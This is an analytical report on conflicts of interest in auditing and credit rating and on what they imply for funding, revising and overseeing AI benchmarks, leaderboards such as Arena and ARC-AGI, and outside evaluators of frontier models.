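Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it kept out of its accounts. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits for the previous four years by $586 million, and it went bankrupt within a month. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for Enron. Carl Bass, a specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from work on Enron. Andersen staff later destroyed documents about the audit. In 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients.

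A large audit firm's reputation can be a weak incentive for a partner whose career depends on one client. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and exposure destroyed the firm, so DeAngelo's theory would have predicted better behaviour. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston office and its lead partner than to Andersen as a whole.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The European Union adopted its own rules for listed companies, banks and insurers in 2014. The international accountants' code also includes a test for fee dependence. The table matches the main rules to the code's five threats to independence.

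| Rule | Requirement | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on non-audit services (US) | The auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or run its internal audit, among other services | Self-review, self-interest, advocacy |
| Partner rotation (US) | The lead and reviewing partners leave the client after five years | Familiarity |
| Cooling-off period (US) | A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officials worked on its audit, for that firm, within the past year | Familiarity, self-interest |
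| Audit committee (US) | Independent directors, instead of executives, choose, pay and supervise the auditor | Intimidation, self-interest |
| Firm rotation (EU) | The company changes audit firms after 10 years, or up to 20 with a public tender and 24 with joint auditors, where national law allows | Familiarity, self-interest |
| Cap on non-audit fees (EU) | Fees for permitted extra services stay below 70% of average audit fees over the past three years | Self-interest |
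| 15% test (EU and international code) | Extra safeguards apply when one client supplies more than 15% of the firm's fees for several years | Self-interest, intimidation |

Under the EU's version of the 15% test, a firm that exceeds the limit for three years must tell the client's audit committee, which then considers whether another auditor should review the work. The international code calls for a review sooner and normally requires the firm to resign after five years.

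The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). According to the SEC (2026), the board registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines them. Before the Act, the profession wrote its own auditing standards and firms reviewed each other. The PCAOB leaves most ties between auditors and clients in place, but it raises the chance that someone will expose bad work, whichever of the five threats caused it.

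### Non-audit fees, rotation and cooling-off

Before Enron collapsed, American regulators relied partly on disclosure to protect auditor independence. The SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, in force from 2001, required most public companies to tell shareholders about the extra services their auditor provided. Researchers could use these disclosures to study whether the services compromised audits.

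Many of these studies looked at going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a client may not survive the coming year. Such a warning can frighten lenders and anger managers, so an auditor who wants to please the client should issue fewer of them. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between these warnings and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* examined 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013 and also found no significant relation. However, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors in Australia with higher non-audit fees gave fewer warnings to distressed clients.

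*Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* points out that the null results may partly reflect blunt measures. Whether an auditor issues a warning about a troubled company is a yes-or-no measure, so it misses many smaller concessions. Studies of later years also cover a market where the law had already banned the most troublesome services. The evidence is therefore a poor guide to what would happen without the ban, but it does weaken the claim that every extra dollar of consulting corrupts an audit. The EU's fee cap also depends on this doubtful link between consulting fees and worse audits.

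Fee dependence has a similar record. An earlier study found that in 2003, unlike in 2001, American auditors gave more warnings to the clients whose fees they depended on most. Kao, Li and Zhang, in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity*, followed the relationship to 2011 and found little association after 2003. They concluded that the caution in 2003 was probably a temporary reaction to public scrutiny. The results after 2003 don't support the retention model's prediction that auditors favour their biggest clients, though reputation, lawsuits and inspections may have offset the incentive to do so. The study also doesn't show that 15% is the right limit.

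Evidence on rotating audit partners is mixed. Clive Lennox and colleagues reported in 2014 that auditors in China required more corrections to clients' accounts in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first. The departing partner may have been careful because a successor was about to see the files. But Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz, using PCAOB data on American partners, found no evidence in 2021 that audits got worse during a partner's tenure, and little benefit from bringing in a new partner.

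Changing the whole audit firm costs more, because the new auditor must learn the business. Italy has required such changes since the 1970s. Mara Cameran and colleagues found in 2015 that new Italian auditors worked longer hours for lower fees, and that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change. Spain briefly had a similar rule, and Emiliano Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues found no evidence that it made auditors more likely to issue going-concern warnings. The PCAOB considered firm rotation in 2011 but dropped the idea after the House of Representatives voted to forbid it.

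Some evidence supports the cooling-off rule. In 2004 Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that employed former partners of their audit firm as officers or directors. The following year, Marshall Geiger and two colleagues studied a broader group of hires and found no such pattern. A one-year wait imposes little burden, but it mainly stops auditors from moving directly from an audit to the company's finance department, and they can still hope for a job there later.

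### Inspecting the auditor

The evidence for inspections is stronger. Some countries, including China, long prevented the PCAOB from inspecting local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection gave more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began, so general differences between countries probably don't explain the results.

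Clients still paid all these auditors, so inspection seems to improve audits even without a change in who pays. The back-checks in Gujarat may also have improved audits. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*, they also use its inspection reports to compare audit firms. Good inspection results can help a firm keep clients, which partly offsets the reward for leniency.

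Auditors can also game inspections of their own work. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the information came from a former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired. The firm used the lists to review the selected audits before the inspections. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

An inspector's own independence needs protection too. A levy on public companies and brokers provides most of the PCAOB's money, so no audit firm can threaten to withhold a fee. But the SEC appoints the board and approves its budget, and it cut the 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. The new chairman spent 40 years at the audit firm EY. *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reports that he plans to change the inspection programme, and in August Cohn reported that the board would close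 its Office of the Investor Advocate. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that a new SEC group may take over as the main enforcer against auditor misconduct. These changes may not weaken inspections, but they show that an oversight body can depend on politics even when it doesn't rely on fees from the industry it oversees.

### Few clients and unsettled standards

The CDO evidence is probably the most relevant to frontier AI. CDOs were new and complicated, a few large banks brought repeat business, and the rating agencies decided how much to depart from their own models. AI evaluators have similar discretion over test conditions and how to treat cheating, and developers can often run a public test before paying an outsider to repeat it. If an evaluator published its scoring rule in advance and disclosed every later departure from it, outsiders could compare its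 results with its rule, as Griffin and Tang did for CDO ratings only after the crash.

The Chilean finding also suggests that leniency can appear as soon as a client has a second assessor to turn to, so a market with only two or three AI evaluators could already have the problem. Under a monopoly, nobody else would be in a position to catch the evaluator's mistakes, and testing a frontier model is much less routine than testing an exhaust. Assigning evaluators to developers would limit developers' choice without creating a monopoly.

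Payment alone had modest effects on S&P and on the factory auditors. An effect of that size in AI would matter mostly for systems near a threshold. Unsettled standards could make the effect larger by giving evaluators more discretion.

The reassuring results on accountants' fees are the least applicable to AI evaluators. Those accountants faced lawsuits, licensing and, after 2002, inspection, and most had many other clients. By contrast, an AI evaluator funded entirely by equal fees from frontier developers would need at least seven of them to keep each below the 15% limit. METR would pass this test easily, because the test does not count its dependence on developers for access.

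Rotating firms would also be awkward, because a three-year dip in quality, as in Italy, would span several generations of models, and there are few specialist evaluators to rotate among. Rotating individuals within an organisation would be less disruptive, and the factory data give some reason to try it.

Inspecting evaluators looks more promising, and Brundage and colleagues want a body for AI modelled on the PCAOB. But a PCAOB inspector can compare an audit with a detailed standard that the audited company did not write. Without an agreed standard for AI evaluations, an inspector could check whether the evaluator ran the tests it reported, but could not easily say whether they were the right tests.

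## Benchmarks and leaderboards: how test makers set and change their measures

There is no agreed general standard for testing AI models, but a few popular benchmarks partly serve as one. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and buyers and journalists use them to compare products. Many of these benchmarks began as academic or nonprofit projects, but several of the organisations behind them now take money from the developers whose models they rank.

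### From tasks to a published score

A benchmark setter starts by choosing tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, makes a series of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI and looks for tasks that people find easy and AI systems find hard. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public attempted each task in the second version, and the foundation kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. Epoch AI, a research organisation, makes FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Each problem must have an answer that a computer can check, such as an integer or a matrix, so problems that ask for a written proof are excluded. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* suggests that this restriction explains why models' FrontierMath scores differed from their results in its author's own tests.

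A test maker also needs an answer key, a harness and a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and ARC Prize scores models on whether they finish and how many actions they need. For comparison, it had about 500 members of the public play the games.

A developer that knows the questions can train its model on the answers, so most test makers keep some questions hidden. This is difficult when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the test maker has to send the questions there. ARC Prize therefore calls its main test set "semi-private". It requires developers to agree not to retain the data, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

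Test makers need money at several of these stages. Experts expect payment for writing hard questions, and running the tests is expensive. ARC Prize takes donations and computing credits from AI companies, and when it announced its verification programme, it named five frontier developers whose sponsorship supports ARC-AGI-3. Its policy gives sponsors no access to hidden tasks and no say over methods or timing. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about it. Three academics review the testing method, but not individual results.

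Test makers also decide whose models to test. ARC Prize admits commercial models to its verified leaderboard only if their developers earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that such companies have commercial reasons not to tailor a model to one test. The rule is defensible, but it keeps small commercial developers off the main ranking. ARC Prize also caps the cost of a single run on semi-private tasks at $10,000, yet it has published 12 runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. Applying the cap to only some developers would favour expensive models.

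### FrontierMath and the company that owns it

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed OpenAI's involvement but did not explain who owned the problems until January 2025.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

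Epoch had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but Epoch acknowledged that many of them had not known. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them had believed that only Epoch would use their work.

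In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that drew attention to the arrangement, Epoch pointed to two safeguards. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and a holdout set would allow independent checks. But *bruce's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the holdout set did not exist yet. Epoch's lead mathematician could not vouch for the o3 score at the time, as The Decoder also reported.

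None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But OpenAI could have gained an advantage without doing so, for instance by trying several versions of a model or harness and keeping the one that solved the most. No competitor had the same opportunity. A holdout set of 50 problems could reveal only a large advantage, because a score of 25% on it would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

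OpenAI's own runs are also hard to compare with Epoch's. Epoch AI explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it had no part in OpenAI's runs. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing power, and it tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch later used 290.

Epoch promised to disclose future sponsorship and data access from the start, and its later record is better. In July 2025 xAI paid it to test Grok 4 and provided computing credits. Epoch disclosed both and signed no non-disclosure agreement. It published a score of 2% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Eight of the 48 attempts hit technical errors, and Epoch generally counted such attempts as wrong. An evaluator eager to please a client would probably have excluded them.

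The benchmark's largest known fault was errors in its problems, which had nothing to do with who paid for it. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it released a second version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar. The old scores had therefore understated how much mathematics AI could do, but comparisons between models had mostly been sound.

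OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch has since added problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, and an editorial board selects them. A sponsor gains much less from early access to these problems because there are no solutions to see.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The visitors therefore write the questions and act as the answer key. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from the results of paired contests. On the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

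1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (April 2025) argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large developers. They analysed about two million contests involving 243 models. Developers could test several private variants of a model and publish only the best one. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs in the period they studied.

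To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of a model from the AI developer Cohere. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four competing models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Singh and colleagues also found that developers received very unequal amounts of data. Based on how many contests each model took part in, they estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. On the busiest days, a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in as many as 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

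Arena data can help a developer prepare for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

Arena replied that any developer could submit variants, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that large labs tested more models because they built more. It said the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. ArenaHard used a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so it could not measure how much a model would gain with real voters. Arena showed its most capable models more often to give visitors a better experience.

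The sharpest disagreement was over how much a developer gained by testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and put it at around 100 points for ten variants in one passage and around 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that such figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said the bias would disappear as new votes came in.

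Arena seems to be right that the higher simulated figure was exaggerated, but its point about noise supports the criticism, because picking the highest of several scores inflates the result more when scores are noisy. The score of each of Cohere's identical copies had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If Meta's 27 variants had been identical and equally noisy, the highest-scoring one would on average have scored about 21 points too high until new votes corrected it. That is a small gain in win rate, but at the time it could move a model up several places on the leaderboard.

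Even with fresh votes, developers gain an advantage from choosing among variants that really differ. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. The resulting score accurately reflects how much visitors like the model, but it misleads readers who take it as a general measure of ability, because developers have been selecting for whatever pleases voters. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's reply did not address this incentive.

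For example, Meta had just entered a version of Llama 4 on Arena's leaderboard that differed from the model it released to the public. Arena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the public version and changed its rules.

Arena was defending its own product, and several of its critics worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues disclosed this, and they had first contacted Arena because one of Cohere's models seemed to be appearing too rarely. Anyone can check the main statistical arguments, so judging them depends little on either side's motives.

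Arena accepted some of the criticism and now keeps a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods. Under its September 2025 policy, models with higher scores were still more likely to appear in a contest (LMArena, 2025). In the version dated 30 April 2026, the chance was "typically uniform", with exceptions for new and leading models (Arena, 2026). If a developer has tested a model anonymously, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. But developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately, a practice that Singh and colleagues had considered the most urgent to change.

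### The leaderboard as a business

The LMArena project became a company in April 2025 and wrote at the time that it had not fully worked out a business model. In September it launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, which tells companies in detail how visitors respond to their models. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft.

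The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay for what they use, so they can leave quickly. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said it competed "for the same dollar" as companies that supply people to help train models.

When LMArena launched the service, it promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method regardless of commercial interests. Visitors cast the votes, so LMArena cannot skew the results as easily as a hired auditor can. But it decides how often models appear, which votes to filter out and how to divide questions into categories. It also sells information about the preferences that determine the public ranking, so a developer that pays can prepare better than one that doesn't, even if LMArena treats votes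 on their models identically.

The start of the paid service offers a natural test, much like S&P's switch to charging bond issuers in 1974. Researchers could compare how customers' and non-customers' Arena ratings changed after September 2025, relative to their scores on benchmarks whose makers sell nothing to developers. If customers gained no more than others, that would be good evidence that the payments had not distorted the ranking. The study would need a list of customers and the dates they first paid.

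Design Arena, which ranks models on visual design, has the same business model as Arena. It gets most of its revenue from private evaluations and data for AI developers, according to Sacra's *Design Arena*.

Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one number, sells subscriptions to businesses choosing AI systems and runs private tests for AI companies. Its founders told the podcast Latent Space in early 2026 that nobody could pay to appear in the public rankings. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the weight of each component and marks the ones with private questions. Outsiders can use this information to check for some kinds of favouritism, though they would also need to know which developers were customers.

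Vals AI charges developers for testing, so readers of its scores would want to know whether the developer paid for a given test and whether Vals would have published a bad result. Epoch addressed both questions in two sentences in its note on Grok 4, so such disclosure takes little effort.

### Humanity's Last Exam and Scale AI

Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, also makes benchmarks. Scale and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult questions in more than 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

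*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists an organising team that came mainly from the two institutions and included Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale, and Wang left to lead Meta's AI work. A company partly owned by one frontier developer therefore had a role in a test that many people used to compare all of them. Scale has also built a leaderboard that competes with Arena. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that Scale's leaderboard uses votes from unpaid contributors in more than 100 countries.

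Scale could sell training data that resembles its own exam, perhaps unintentionally. Chemists hired to write both test questions and training examples may well produce similar work for each. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists Scale and Arena among the evaluators that hide part of their process, which makes such overlaps hard for outsiders to find. One check would be to compare the models of Scale's customers with those of other developers on HLE and on an exam of similar difficulty from an organisation that sells no training data. If the customers' models did equally well on both exams, the concern would be much weaker.

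The makers of HLE have revised it for reasons that apply to every developer. Models with web access could look up some of the answers, so the makers removed the searchable questions they found and replaced some with questions from a reserve, as Scale Labs explains. They have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' October 2026 announcement of version 5 of its index.

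People who run a benchmark can also change what it measures. Artificial Analysis used only the 2,158 questions without images from the original exam so that it could compare models that cannot process pictures. Its score for a model may therefore differ from Scale's, and neither is comparable with an HLE-Diamond score.

### Two scores for one model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI complained about ARC Prize's standard test harness, which discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize had given Sol a score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with two features of its own software, one that preserved the model's reasoning between actions and one that summarised long histories instead of cutting them off.

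François Chollet, a founder of ARC Prize, replied that a harness built for the benchmark would be unacceptable but general features available to any customer were fair. He accepted that different settings could make models harder to compare. ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in September with two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it writes for itself. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features for managing memory.

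ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and scored 100% in ARC Prize's *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quoted ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for that model on the standard harness and reported 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
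| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 also comes from ARC Prize's results list. It is evidently the score with the adapter, because it is far above the standard score.

The standard figures support claims about how models compare when they have the same tools. Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on that measure, even though Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's own features, which any customer can use. The 100% supports the claim that Astra can complete the whole benchmark with those features. It is weak evidence that Astra is better than its competitors, since several of them also score above 97% with their developers' features.

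The adapter may give a fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize found that, with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. However, ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should succeed with the standard harness, and it did not claim that Astra had reached that point.

People often mixed the two measures. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The comparable scores, 62.7% and 7.8%, still showed a large improvement. ARC Prize has promised to label the two conditions clearly, but its results list puts Sol's 7.78% and GPT-6.2's 100% in the same column without harness labels.

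ARC Prize changed its criteria after a developer made a complaint that had merit. The new test condition was open to other developers, and ARC Prize kept the old one, which makes the change look less like capture by the developer. If ARC Prize had replaced the standard harness with the adapter, the record would no longer show Fable 5.2's lead.

### Who makes benchmarks, and what they measure

Benchmarks influenced AI research long before leaderboard companies existed. Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace their rise to the late 1980s and 1990s. AI researchers had pursued many approaches without an agreed way to measure progress. American government funders then pushed them to compete on shared datasets with numerical scores. This made results easy to compare and helped lead to deep learning. Koch and Peterson argue that it also narrowed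 the field, because researchers found it harder to get support for methods that explained more but scored lower.

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Emily Denton and two colleagues found that datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of the dataset uses they recorded up to June 2021. With such concentration, one dataset maker's choices can affect thousands of papers, much as one magazine's formula affected law schools. This does not prove bias, since a good dataset deserves to be popular.

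A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. For example, an arithmetic test with long, confusing questions may partly measure reading instead. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Many covered concepts whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "reasoning" or "safety". Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models, so some reported differences may have been due to chance.

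These weaknesses arise without any pressure from developers, but they make it easier for developers to influence a benchmark. If nobody has defined "reasoning", a test maker can choose puzzles, mathematics or computer programs and justify each equally well. A sponsor could then favour whichever its model does best. Researchers can check a benchmark's validity by testing whether its scores predict performance on other tasks that should need the same ability. For instance, if higher ARC-AGI-3 scores did not go with faster learning in unfamiliar software, they would be poor evidence of a general ability to learn.

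### Revision and capture

Test makers have to revise their tests as models improve. Ten models on ARC Prize's results list all score 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, so that version can no longer distinguish between them. Such a benchmark is called saturated, and replacing it helps readers.

A test maker can also use saturation as an excuse to favor a sponsor. Suppose two tests had both become too easy, and the test maker replaced only the one on which the sponsor's competitor had been ahead. Each decision would look reasonable on its own. The test maker would have less room to choose selectively if it announced a rule in advance, such as retiring any test once five developers score above 95%.

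Artificial Analysis's changes to its Intelligence Index show why timing matters. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, version 4.0 dropped three benchmarks that AI companies often cited in their marketing. This is some evidence that Artificial Analysis is independent of those companies. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a small update that corrected grading errors and left the rankings largely unchanged. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 on 4 September, just after GPT-6 Astra had scored no higher on the index than the model it replaced. The new version removed a saturated science test, added harder tasks and gave more weight to hidden questions.

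The stated reasons were good, and the company described the update as part of a revision already under way. But one of the new tests came from Surge, which also helps developers train models, and this created a new potential conflict of interest. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka warns that a difference between scores from two versions of a test may come from the test instead of the models. Readers could judge the revision's effect if the company scored the same models on both versions.

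Epoch has done much of this well. It warned readers a month before correcting FrontierMath, kept the old version online and logged each change with its date. However, when it increased the token limit tenfold in November 2025, it reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. Older models kept their scores from the lower limit. If those models had been running out of tokens, comparisons with them somewhat exaggerated progress. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* is similarly detailed. In October 2026, Arena reported there that it had replaced simple rules for detecting one kind of failure by AI agents with an AI judge, and explained what the rules had got wrong.

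Equal access is the hardest condition to meet. Epoch kept the old version of FrontierMath available, but OpenAI still had privileged access to both versions. Arena lets every developer test private variants, but developers with more variants and more money learn more from the tests. Setting an equal limit on private tests or publishing every result would reduce this advantage, but developers might then test less on Arena and pay it less.

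Developers also revise scores they have published. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A competitor's FrontierMath score fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that such figures often change in the last hours before a launch because developers are still settling the harness and the grading. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published score.

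## Outside evaluators of frontier models: funding, access and control of the report

Anyone can rerun a public benchmark once a model is on sale, but an evaluator needs the developer's consent to test the model before release or to learn how the company uses it internally. The developer decides which version to supply and for how long, and usually has some say over what the evaluator publishes. METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, all work under these conditions, but they disagree about whom an evaluator can accept money from.

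### Three funding policies

METR accepts no money from AI companies. It relies on donors, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct, but in an earlier appeal for funds, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, on conditions such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts below half of its funding.

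The case for this policy is that developers can't threaten to withdraw funding they don't provide. But good evaluators are expensive to hire. Barnes explained that METR has to compete with frontier companies' pay because it has to recruit people who might otherwise work there. METR has raised enough to do so, but Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

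METR still depends on developers for access and free tokens. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a dispute with one developer could disrupt work unrelated to that company. According to NPR, METR has acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Its funding statement doesn't give the tokens' monetary value, so outsiders can't compare them with its donations. Donors could also exert pressure. Someone who donates because they fear humans will lose control of AI may value an alarming report more than a reassuring one, though METR has published reassuring conclusions about several models.

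Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out nearly the opposite policy. Apollo generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It never accepts a fee that depends on the result, and it refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

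In Bolton and colleagues' model, a guaranteed fee removes the incentive to inflate a rating, but only for the current job. A developer can pay in full for an unwelcome report and hire someone else next time. The retention inequality therefore still applies to Apollo, with V equal to the value of its future contracts. Apollo's published norms do not limit the share of its income that may come from one developer. However, Apollo treats fees as the arrangement for now and leaves room for other mechanisms once the field matures.

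SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and takes nothing from others, and it discloses in every public report whether the company paid. Because these payments only cover costs, SecureBio has no profit to lose, but staff whose salaries they fund could still lose their jobs if the work stopped. Government contracts reduce that risk. SecureBio has won work from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it belongs to a consortium that will monitor chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI for the European Commission.

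The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, granted a much larger sum, $17.2 million, to SecureBio's Detection team, which looks for new pathogens in waste water and nasal swabs. SecureBio said that its AI team has separate leaders and budgets, that the grant may fund only detection, and that it places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may publish. These are real protections, but SecureBio expects a full-scale detection system to cost significantly more, so the organisation as a whole has a reason to want OpenAI's continued goodwill.

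Apollo's rule against outside grants would apparently forbid such a gift, at least if the foundation counted as part of OpenAI, while METR's policy would forbid fees like Apollo's. Comparing SecureBio's assessments from before and after the grant could show whether the money influenced them. If its judgements of OpenAI's models became milder relative to its judgements of other companies' models with similar scores, the separation between the teams would look inadequate.

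### A standard written by evaluators

Evaluators wrote the AEF-1 standard themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, and several organisations have adopted it. SecureBio co-developed the standard and has published how it meets each of the five parts. METR's *Careers* page lists AEF-1 among the standards METR has contributed to.

| Part of AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice | What remains open |
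|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Tests versions close to the one the public will use, asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, and reports which it received | The developer can refuse a request or allow too little time |
| Conflicts of interest | Discloses funding and other conflicts, refuses payment that depends on results, and lets no developer control its work | Future work and access may still depend on results |
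| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and text of its public reports | The developer reads the report before publication |
| Methods and results | Publishes settings, scores and the period of access, and explains how any shortage of access probably affected its judgement | Outsiders can't repeat a test that uses private questions |
| Sensitive information | Withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property, and states whether this materially affects its conclusions | Someone has to decide what is hazardous or confidential |

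Developers can point out confidential business information in SecureBio's reports but have no authority to remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio is therefore in a stronger position than METR was in June 2026, when OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol's risk that relied on non-public information.

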